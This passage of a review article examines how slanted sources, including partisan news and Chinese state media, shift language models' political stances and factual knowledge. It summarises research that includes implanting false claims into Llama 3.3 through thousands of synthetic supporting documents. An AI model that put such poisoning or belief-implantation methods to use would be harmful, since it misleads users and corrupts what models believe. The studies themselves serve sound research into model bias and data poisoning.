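| Dallas Morning News for Bush | Under 1% |

The more influential endorsements were only mildly surprising. The Sun-Times, for example, had a 58 percent chance of endorsing Gore but endorsed Bush. The percentage of readers persuaded by each newspaper is also an estimate from the model, since the researchers did not count how many changed their minds.

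If readers adjust for slant completely, a predictable newspaper cannot help its party on average. The Times gives Gore a small boost the 90 percent of the time it endorses him, but its endorsement of Bush in the other 10 percent would hurt Gore about nine times as much, so the two effects cancel out. Knight and Chiang tested this by adding a term for any influence an endorsement had regardless of its credibility. They found no significant influence of that kind, which is consistent with readers adjusting fully.

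Credibility mattered even more among moderate readers alone, which is evidence against the explanation that moderates are simply easier to persuade and more likely to read moderate newspapers. However, the result was weaker when each newspaper's readers were allowed to follow a separate trend, and it was no longer significant when a newspaper's leaning was estimated from everyone in its area instead of from its readers. When the two elections were analysed separately, the result was significant in 2004 but not in 2000. The study is reasonable evidence that American readers discount predictable endorsements, but it does not show that they adjust for facts missing from news articles.

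### Corrections from unlikely sources

The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested whether corrections work better when they come from someone who seems to have a reason not to make them. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, which appeared in print in 2017, studied the false rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would require elderly patients to discuss euthanasia with government officials. In May 2010 he randomly assigned 1,596 people to five groups. One group read no article. The others read:

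- The rumour alone
- The rumour and a correction citing medical and retirement organisations
- The same text with an added correction from a Republican senator, John Isakson
- The same text with an added correction from a Democratic congressman, Earl Blumenauer

Of the people who read nothing, 50 percent rejected the rumour, compared with 58 percent of those who read Isakson's correction. Reading the rumour alone lowered the rate by about five points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

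Calvert's model of political advice, which Berinsky cites, predicts this advantage for Isakson. An adviser who recommends what everyone expected provides little information, but one who rejects a policy he was expected to support can change a listener's mind. A Republican who denies a rumour damaging to Democrats is like the Courier when it prints an unwelcome claim.

The evidence that Isakson's party made the difference is weaker. In the full sample, the three corrections did not differ significantly. Isakson's did best among the 876 people who passed two tests of attention, and among both Democrats and Republicans, but its lead over Blumenauer's was not significant even in the attentive group. The two men's statements also used different words, and Isakson had a personal reason to defend the law's provisions on end-of-life care because he had helped to draft them.

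The effect had faded when Berinsky questioned the attentive participants again about a week later. Rejection of the rumour had fallen by about 10 points among those who had read Isakson's correction, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant. Readers may therefore recognise strong evidence at first but later forget it.

### Too much distrust

People who discount every report from the other side can remain wrong even when nobody lies. Davis demonstrated this with a computer simulation in *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* (2020), based on a model by the philosophers James Owen Weatherall and Cailin O'Connor. The simulation works as follows:

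1. Create 200 agents and give each one random initial beliefs about three unrelated questions.
2. Each question asks whether option B is better than option A. A succeeds 50 percent of the time and B succeeds 51 percent of the time, but the agents know only that B is slightly better or slightly worse.
3. Agents who think B is better try it 50 times and honestly share the results. The others stick with A, which teaches them nothing.
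4. Every agent revises its beliefs, but gives less weight to results from agents whose beliefs are further from its own.
5. Repeat this for 20 rounds.

For the fourth step, the rule is

new belief = d × old belief + (1 − d) × belief after fully trusting the report

where d is twice the distance between the two agents' beliefs, up to a maximum of 1. At a distance of 0.5 or more, an agent therefore ignores the report completely.

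When agents trusted each other, they all soon learned that B was better on every question. With distrust, some agents still reached the right answers, but others formed several factions, each wrong about at least one question. Beliefs about unrelated subjects became linked, because an agent that was wrong about one question stopped listening to agents that were right about the others.

Weatherall and O'Connor call this kind of distrust defensible for each individual. Davis disagrees, because every agent in the model is honest and the distrust is mistaken. People should trust a source according to how reliable it is, which may have little to do with whether they share its opinions. One commenter objected that distrust might work better than believing everyone if some agents did distort their results. Another pointed out that agents would eventually reach the truth if they always gave others'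 reports some weight.

Real viewers seem less closed-minded than the most distrustful agents. When Broockman and Kalla paid Fox viewers to watch CNN, the viewers learned from it.

### When the filter is too complicated to model

These calculations assume that the reader can describe how a source selects its reports. In 2020 Abram Demski, who studies theories of rational belief, argued that this can be impossible even when the source is completely honest. His proof uses a speaker who announces theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers:

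1. The listener allows for the possibility that the speaker will eventually announce every theorem and nothing else. After enough announcements, the listener considers this more than 50 percent likely.
2. The listener must then think it more than 50 percent likely that the speaker will announce any given theorem, including ones that nobody has mentioned yet.
3. Because the listener believes the speaker is honest, each theorem must also be more than 50 percent likely to be true.
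4. The listener's beliefs would therefore separate every theorem from every statement that the axioms disprove. Mathematicians have shown that no computer program can do this.

It follows that no program can calculate the beliefs of a listener who considers such a wide range of possible speakers and reasons about them perfectly. A critic replied that the difficulty comes from Bayesian theory, not from filtering or honesty. The theory requires people to know all the consequences of a hypothesis as soon as they consider it, which nobody can do for arithmetic. Demski largely agreed, and described the result as more of a problem for orthodox Bayesians than a new discovery about filtered evidence.

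Newspaper readers can avoid the problem with a much simpler model, such as one pair of rates for the Courier's welcome claims and another for its unwelcome ones. The calculation then takes seconds, but the answer will be wrong if the editors change their habits and readers keep using the old rates.

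## How slanted training text shifts a model's opinions

A reader who knows the Courier's politics can discount its praise for the government. Pretraining makes no such adjustment for the source, so a corpus full of praise for a government makes a model more likely to praise that government. Researchers have measured how slanted training text is and how far it moves a model's stance. Nearly all of this work concerns opinions, not whether a model also learns the facts that its training text plays down.

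### The political balance of training corpora

Most developers keep their training data secret, so in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three models with public data: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They randomly sampled English documents from six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

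| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Post-training of OLMo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
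| Dolci DPO | Post-training of OLMo 3 on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political text is a small part of all six datasets, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in each. The imbalance is largest in the post-training data, which contain the least political text.

The classifier's labels contain many errors. On American news articles that people had already rated, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, usually mistaking the rest for neutral. On a smaller set of web documents, it found 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. Correcting for these misses would raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3.

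Neutral documents mislabelled as political are a bigger worry, because about 94 percent of Dolma 3 is neutral. If the classifier mislabelled 1 percent of the neutral documents, those errors would make up about a sixth of everything it labelled left or right. Its instructions could also skew these errors to the left. They list "estate tax" as left-leaning vocabulary and "death tax" as the right-leaning equivalent, but "estate tax" is the ordinary legal name.

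Ceron and colleagues made a second estimate of the imbalance from web addresses. They used the human ratings to sort 94 popular American outlets into 74 that leaned left and 20 that leaned right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09 percent of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20 percent. This supports the direction of the imbalance but is a poor guide to its size, because each document takes the label of its outlet, even though people had rated about 60 percent of the outlets' articles as neutral.

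### A correlation across eight policy issues

The researchers then compared the text with the models' answers on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For the text, they had GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, mark whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. RefinedWeb has 839 documents for more environmental protection and 217 against, a stance of 0.59. On restricting migration it has 234 for and 280 against, a stance of −0.09.

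To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements, such as one proposing free childcare, from European websites that help voters choose a party. They worded each statement six ways, combined each wording with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers into a stance between −1 and 1 on each issue.

The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88. Five of the seven comparisons in this average involve versions of OLMo 3. Falcon2's correlation was also 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. Each correlation is based on only eight data points, one per issue.

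The stances in the pretraining datasets are also too similar to tell which text influenced a model's answers. RefinedWeb's stances correlate with the Pile's at 0.997, so Falcon2's answers must correlate with the Pile's stances at about 0.84 to 0.91, even though Falcon2 wasn't trained on the Pile. Separating the datasets' effects would require datasets whose stances differ more.

A model that has only been pretrained almost certainly got its opinions from its training text. It is still unknown whether the balance between left-leaning and right-leaning documents shapes those opinions, and whether changing it would change the model's answers. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only an association. The correlation is also weak evidence of how far left a model is overall, because it would stay the same if every answer shifted left or right by the same amount.

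### Early experiments with partisan text

Changing only the training text gives much better evidence of cause. An early example is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), in which Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three corpora came from news outlets and three from the discussion site Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus from each source. They then measured the models' agreement with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

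Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on its economic score, moving it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. These averages are small on 20-point scales. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

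The models' political slant also affected how they detected misinformation. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa for this task, those previously trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and those previously trained on right-leaning text did the opposite.

These models are tiny by current standards, the experiment covers only American politics, and the compass test has known faults, including vague statements and a possible libertarian bias. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary partisan journalism can shift a model's stance, even after the researchers removed likely hate speech.

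### State media in Chinese web text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) is the most thorough work on state-controlled text. It contains six linked studies, five of them about China.

In the first study, the researchers searched for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages with about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared these pages with newspaper articles they had traced to government-written scripts and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

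About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Of the documents that mentioned plenary meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee, 24 percent matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still have kept the other 88 percent. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's, a machine manufacturer's, and one for reading fiction. Most matches were partial, and many probably reflect official phrases that spread across the Chinese internet rather than reprints of whole articles.

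Waight and colleagues found 41 times as many matches to state articles as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. That page count leaves out the many copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites. In a fairer comparison, they matched Wikipedia's text the same way as the state articles, and the ratio fell to about 12.

Commercial developers do not publish their corpora, so the second study looked for traces of them in the models' output. The researchers chose 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media, gave models the first ten words of each and checked whether they produced something close to the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The phrases were probably in the models' training data, though they may have come from one of the many sites that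 repeat them.

### Adding state media to a model's training

The third study tested cause directly. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with published weights that had seen very little Chinese. The experiment had four steps:

1. Continue pretraining separate copies of the model on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other news from state-controlled media, or ordinary web pages with no close match to state-coordinated text.
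2. Save each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000.
3. Give every saved copy, and the original model, the same short post-training in English so that they can answer questions.
4. Ask each one 144 questions about China in Chinese, and have GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's is more favourable to China.

The researchers matched the two sets of news by broad topic, year and length to isolate the effect of the scripts, because any Chinese news might make a model more favourable to China.

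After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. Answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 documents show the difference:

| Additional text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
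| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The 80 percent is a share of comparisons won, so it does not measure how much more favourable the answers became. A slightly more favourable answer counts as much as a complete reversal. When GPT-4o instead rated each answer separately, scripted news again had the largest effect.

Comparing the favourability of answers also doesn't measure knowledge, so a model could become much more flattering without losing any damaging facts. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the copy trained on other state-controlled news answered that they are, but added that candidates need government approval and that the government may influence the results. A judge comparing favourability gives one verdict on the whole answer, so the data don't record the damaging facts in it.

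The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have on a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama 2 on them last, and later training text tends to have more influence than earlier text. The post-training was also brief and almost entirely in English, and the effect shrank when the researchers translated the post-training text into Chinese. But they found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

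The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar characters, such as Japanese. English answers changed less, so Waight and colleagues could look for the influence of state media in commercial models by asking the same question in two languages.

### The same question in two languages

In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants could not tell which was which. For 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

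With language models as judges and a larger set of questions, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models' answers in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party in ChatGPT conversations and on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The result was similar. But the researchers estimated that only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in their ChatGPT dataset began with a question or request about Chinese politics.

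The sixth study extended the test to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and government, both in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the freest countries, the local-language answers differed little from the English ones or were more critical.

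Translation could explain some of these gaps, since a translator may soften a criticism or choose a warmer word. The translator in the 37-country study was GPT-4o, which handles some languages better than others. But a general tendency to make text more favourable should also affect questions about foreign countries. When the researchers asked about the United States and China instead, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of the less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China. The main pattern also held in most tests that used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language.

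State control is harder to separate from everything else that differs between languages. People may write more warmly about their own country without government pressure. A question in Chinese may also lead a model to answer as it would for a Chinese user. State control both removes criticism from the web and adds praise, and the audits cannot distinguish the two effects. The Llama experiment is better evidence about state control, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text.

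The commercial models in these audits date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues have since used the newest models available when the article came out to replicate the phrase test, the comparison between Chinese and English, and the 37-country study.

### Language models as judges of slant

Most of these results depend on one language model judging the text of another, and the judging models have leanings too. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six labelling tasks. In the political task, all three shifted strong judgements towards neutral. This is consistent with Ceron's classifier, which marked many left-leaning articles as neutral.

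Agreement between judges does not rule out a shared lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges from different companies a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning one and a balanced one. On a scale where positive scores are left-leaning, the left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5. The judges agreed closely on all three. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average scores of three model judges correlated with human ratings at only 0.63 across 100 answers. The researchers had picked these answers from the condition where the judges disagreed most.

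A lean of this kind would distort some findings more than others. If a classifier rates every document slightly too far left, it will inflate the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents but may hardly affect the correlation across issues. In Waight's audits, the judge compares two answers to the same question, so a constant lean should mostly cancel out. Waight and colleagues also corrected their Chinese and English comparison with human labels, and the estimates barely changed. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which studies how models treat countries in conflict, reached the same main conclusions with a second judge, and hiding the countries' names had little effect on the scores.

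### Whether post-training is responsible

Developers may shape a model's opinions more through post-training than through the text used to pretrain it. Bladon and Bent (2026) tested this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* with seven pairs of small models from different companies. One model in each pair had only been pretrained, and the other had also been post-trained. They described invented incidents to the models, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first country named would not look like bias.

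Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral between countries. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The biggest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1 and was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction that matched their origin, but a split that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight.

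Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already took the same side on most issues before post-training. That seems to conflict with these results, but the two tests measure different things. A model may have learned a stance on welfare or on Xi Jinping without applying it to an imaginary aircraft. Bladon and Bent accept that pretrained models could have leanings that their multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

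Post-training also uses text, so it too can pass on slant from a corpus. OLMo 3's post-training text was more lopsided than anything in its pretraining. In the Llama experiment, the earlier text had an effect even though post-training was kept the same, so post-training cannot be the whole explanation. It may still be the stronger influence in a finished product. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99 percent of the questions. That gap was larger than any they found between languages, although the two companies' pretraining data presumably differ as well.

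### A partisan direction inside a model

A model that has read both parties' arguments can usually write either one. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded the numbers that each of its 32 layers produced, to find the part of the model that separates the parties. At layer 18, she found a direction (a weighted sum of those numbers) on which a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one about 94 percent of the time. When she asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64 percent of the time.

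Tam then pushed the model's internal numbers along this direction while it completed 150 prompts. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by describing universal insurance and a fairer system. When pushed right, it called the policy a "nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed a cost estimate to a real Republican congressman, who does not appear to have made it. On the minimum wage, it cited a left-leaning research institute in one direction and a libertarian one in the other. The direction therefore affects both the model's opinions and the authorities it cites.

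Tam's control over the model's slant was imperfect. When pushed right on repealing Obamacare, the model listed medical organisations that opposed repeal. She describes the changes as systematic but does not count how many of the 150 prompts moved as intended. Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text either. Without it, the model called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam examined one model, and only after post-training, so her experiment shows that the direction influences answers but not which stage of training created it.

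## Whether a model learns facts that its training text plays down

A model can adopt an outlet's opinions and still learn facts that embarrass the outlet's side, as one answer in the Llama 2 experiment on Chinese state media suggested.

Suppose a developer trained a model only on the Courier and similar newspapers. Whether the model knew that employers had added just 20,000 jobs would probably depend on:

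- how many articles mention the figure
- whether they state it or only imply it
- how many articles contradict it
- whether the model can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones

Researchers have tested all four, but mostly with trivia, invented people or arithmetic instead of political news.

### How often the fact appears

Models recall a fact better when more of their training documents mention it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, matched each trivia question with the training documents that named both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

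On a similar set of questions, people did best on the rarest facts, so question difficulty doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal, but hardly changed on those that had few, which the model could seldom answer anyway.

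BLOOM's accuracy rose by about ten points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If news worked the same way, ordinary slant would do little harm. The 126-to-100 gap in newspapers' scandal coverage would lower a model's accuracy on scandals involving the newspapers' own side by about one point. The gap of about 6.5 to 1 on Fox News's website in 2013 would lower accuracy by about eight points. These are rough estimates from an old model, and they don't apply to facts that an outlet never prints.

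Newer models show a similar pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted the results to

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters and S is the number of academic works on the topic, a stand-in for how much training text discusses it. The constants α, β and γ are estimated from the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60 percent of the variation among 16 models. In a straight-line version, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 in the Llama family. A model slightly more than twice as large could therefore make up for having a tenth as many works on a topic. But because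 S measures how much people write about a whole topic, it doesn't show how often they repeat a particular fact.

*LMEnt* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text does not by itself determine whether a model learns or forgets it, and suggested that timing and the way a text refers to its subject may also matter.

How well a model learns a fact also depends on how varied the training examples are. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained either on one sentence repeated many times or on varied restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. After repetition, the models often gave answers that were only approximately right, and they scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Varied examples cut that difference to 3 or 4 points. Further repetition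 did not consistently help the models apply the fact.

A model may have trouble applying unwelcome facts that reach its corpus mainly as wire copy. If fifty outlets print the same agency sentence about the 20,000 jobs, the model may be able to complete the sentence but fail to use the figure when someone asks whether hiring met the forecast.

### Facts that the text only implies

Suppose the Courier never printed the 20,000 figure but did report factory closures and longer queues at job centres. A model might infer from these reports that hiring was weak. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this kind of inference by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five hidden ones, which were given labels such as "City 50337". Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples, and no example identified any of them.

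The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning. It did this more often than a baseline that used the wrong code numbers. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt, the model essentially failed, so it had probably made the inference during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable. In another task, GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions.

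The distances contained random errors, which tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. Slanted hints would not cancel out, because an editor who leaves out the jobs figure will probably leave out some of the factory closures too. In another of the study's tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from individual flips. If the training text had reported only the heads, a model would presumably have learned that the coin always lands heads, because nothing in the examples would show that the tails had been left out.

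Inferences that require several steps are harder. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could answer birth-year questions by linking two facts without writing down the intermediate step. Most models did little better than guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, began to succeed. Most of their advantage disappeared when researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Larger models may do better, and a model that writes out its reasoning could combine the facts when asked, provided it has learned both.

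### Facts that other articles contradict

A corpus may contain both the right figure and a wrong one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. The errors were random in some corpora and all followed one false rule in others.

Measuring which solution a model prefers is tricky. If there are ten equally common wrong answers, a model that merely copies the frequencies will give the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each wrong answer 5 percent. It will then seem to prefer the truth to any single error. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up all the possible errors:

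share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

When the errors in its training text were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent means no preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49 percent. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar contrast. When errors that followed a consistent rule outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, models preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 to 20 they preferred it in 90 percent.

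A model might still be slightly more likely to give the true jobs figure if every pro-government newspaper invented its own, but probably not if they all printed the same false one. State-controlled outlets that publish from a common script are closer to the second case. Krestnikov did find an exception, in which a false rule changed only the first multiplication in each problem and the correct solution kept a share of about 56 percent. Results from arithmetic also may not apply to news or to much larger models.

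In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 supporting documents for each of 24 false claims, mixed them with as many ordinary web pages, and used the mix to continue training Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. One claim was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The model's original training text contradicted this, but when a false claim was plausible, the new training usually overrode the original text. The model then used the claim to answer indirectly related questions, and its answers kept supporting it through four turns of debate with another model. Absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity, were less robust.

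Models typically learned the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about them. A single newspaper would rarely publish that much about one disputed fact, though many outlets together might.

Slocum and colleagues also added a notice to every document warning that its content was false. Models then learned absurd claims less well, but the notice had little or no effect on how well they learned plausible ones. A model might therefore learn the true figure from a Courier article headed "Opposition leader falsely claims employers added only 20,000 jobs". But the comparison is imperfect, because the experimental documents supported the claim at length after the notice, while the Courier would argue against it. The result also means that a correction placed above a false story may not stop a model from learning the story.

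### Learning which sources to trust

People discount a source that has often been wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model could learn to do the same:

1. Give famous people random code names.
2. Write sentences that match code names to people, each beginning with one of two random tags. One tag always introduces correct matches and the other always introduces wrong ones.
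3. Train the model on these sentences together with questions and answers that reveal the correct matches.
4. Train it on sentences about new code names, using both tags but no questions or answers.
5. Ask about the new people.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model answered questions better about people introduced by the reliable tag. It had learned which tag marked reliable text and applied this to new text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this as another case of inferring a hidden fact, here the source's reliability, from scattered evidence.

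The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters. It mostly disappeared if a person's name came before the code name. On direct questions about who a code name referred to, a completely new tag outperformed the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain.

A more serious problem with a one-sided corpus is that the model favours sources that agree with the rest of the training text, since it has no other evidence of what is true. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, showed this with conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. They attributed the biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and varied how often other text agreed with each group. The model favoured neither group when both had equal support, but when one had more, the model also favoured that group's claims about other people, which no other text supported.

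In a corpus made up of the Courier and its allies, an outlet that printed the unwelcome figure would contradict most of the others. A model could learn to rate that outlet as unreliable because it printed the correct figure.

Professional style wouldn't help much either. In the same study, the model preferred claims written in newspaper style to claims written like social media posts about 61 percent of the time, but the Courier's misleading articles and the bureau's accurate release are both formal.

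In Slocum and colleagues' larger model, replacing well-known institutions with fictional ones, or removing institutions altogether, made no clear difference to how well the model learned false claims. This may be because all the new documents agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that larger models automatically give reputable sources more weight.

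### Domain names in training text

Developers can make sources easier to recognise by putting a label, such as a website's domain name, at the start of each document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this with small models in an earlier *Physics of Language Models* paper. One-eighth of the training text described people the models were supposed to learn about. The rest was junk about 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for a model to memorise.

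Junk text cut the amount of useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times. Adding the same marker to every useful document reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the models learned to prioritize marked documents without being instructed to. When the junk instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did not reduce the useful knowledge stored. Repeating the same talking points may therefore crowd out other facts less than varied trivia does.

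More recent work uses real web addresses as labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, averaged over nine tasks. Labels for quality or topic did not speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested addresses scrambled into meaningless codes and concluded that labels mainly group documents by source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also make a model worse at working out from a short passage what kind of text it is reading.

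These studies measured models' general performance or their knowledge of invented people, not their knowledge of political facts. Although a source label might help a model separate the Courier's articles from the statistics bureau's releases, it cannot separate the Courier's headline about unemployment from the 20,000 figure in the ninth paragraph, because both come from the same website.

### Holding a fact and volunteering it

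A model holds a fact if it gives the fact when someone asks directly. It volunteers the fact if it includes it in answer to a broader question. Different questions test each ability:

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| How many jobs did employers add last month? | Whether the model holds the figure |
| How is the economy doing? | Whether it volunteers the figure |
| Why was hiring so strong last month? | Whether it uses the figure to correct the question |

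A model trained on the Courier could pass the first test and fail the others. Its training text would include many articles about the economy that start with unemployment, and the model may describe the economy in the same order.

Models sometimes fail to use facts they have learned. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a GPT model and a Mistral model answered more than 80 percent of direct questions about political facts correctly, but often failed to correct false assumptions in loaded questions. They corrected more of these assumptions when they had learned the relevant facts better.

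Omissions also occur outside politics. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) examined 368 answers a model gave about companies' privacy policies. In 12 cases the model ignored or left out relevant information unless the user explicitly asked for it. Another 12 times it copied the policies' euphemistic, marketing-like language. The model was given the policies, so missing knowledge cannot explain the omissions.

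Slocum and colleagues measured separately whether a model states a claim when asked and whether it brings the claim up unprompted. Their first models kept mentioning a false claim they had been trained on in unrelated conversations. Adding ordinary web pages and a special prefix to the training documents made these mentions much rarer, but the models still gave the false claim when asked. Developers can therefore change how often a model brings up a claim without removing the claim from the model.

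When a model leaves out a fact, researchers have to check whether it learned the fact. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested this by asking models questions about Nigeria in four Nigerian languages and letting them answer in the same language or in English. Answering in English changed accuracy by at most two points, so the models mostly lacked the facts rather than the ability to express them.

Models may also hold facts that direct questions don't reveal. *Inside-Out* (2025) used three models' internal activity to score possible answers and measured, on average, 40 percent more knowledge than any test of their outputs did. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), whose full title ends with "Mostly Not", disputes this. When a model comes from a company subject to state censorship, its omissions may not come from the corpus. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that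 the Chinese model DeepSeek was more biased about Taiwan in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what its training text would predict.

### The experiment nobody has done

No published study appears to have trained a model only on partisan news and then tested whether it had learned facts unfavorable to that side. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) came closest. The researchers adapted existing models to online news, television or radio and used them to predict Americans' answers to surveys about Covid-19 and consumer confidence. They tested predictions of opinion rather than knowledge of facts, and the models had already been trained on other text. Feng and colleagues also started with pretrained models, and they measured political leaning.

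A better test could work like this:

1. List several hundred facts from official statistics and court records, not from news articles, so that the list includes facts the outlets ignored. Half should hurt the left and half the right.
2. Count how many articles in each outlet's archive state, imply or contradict each fact, treating wire copies as one article.
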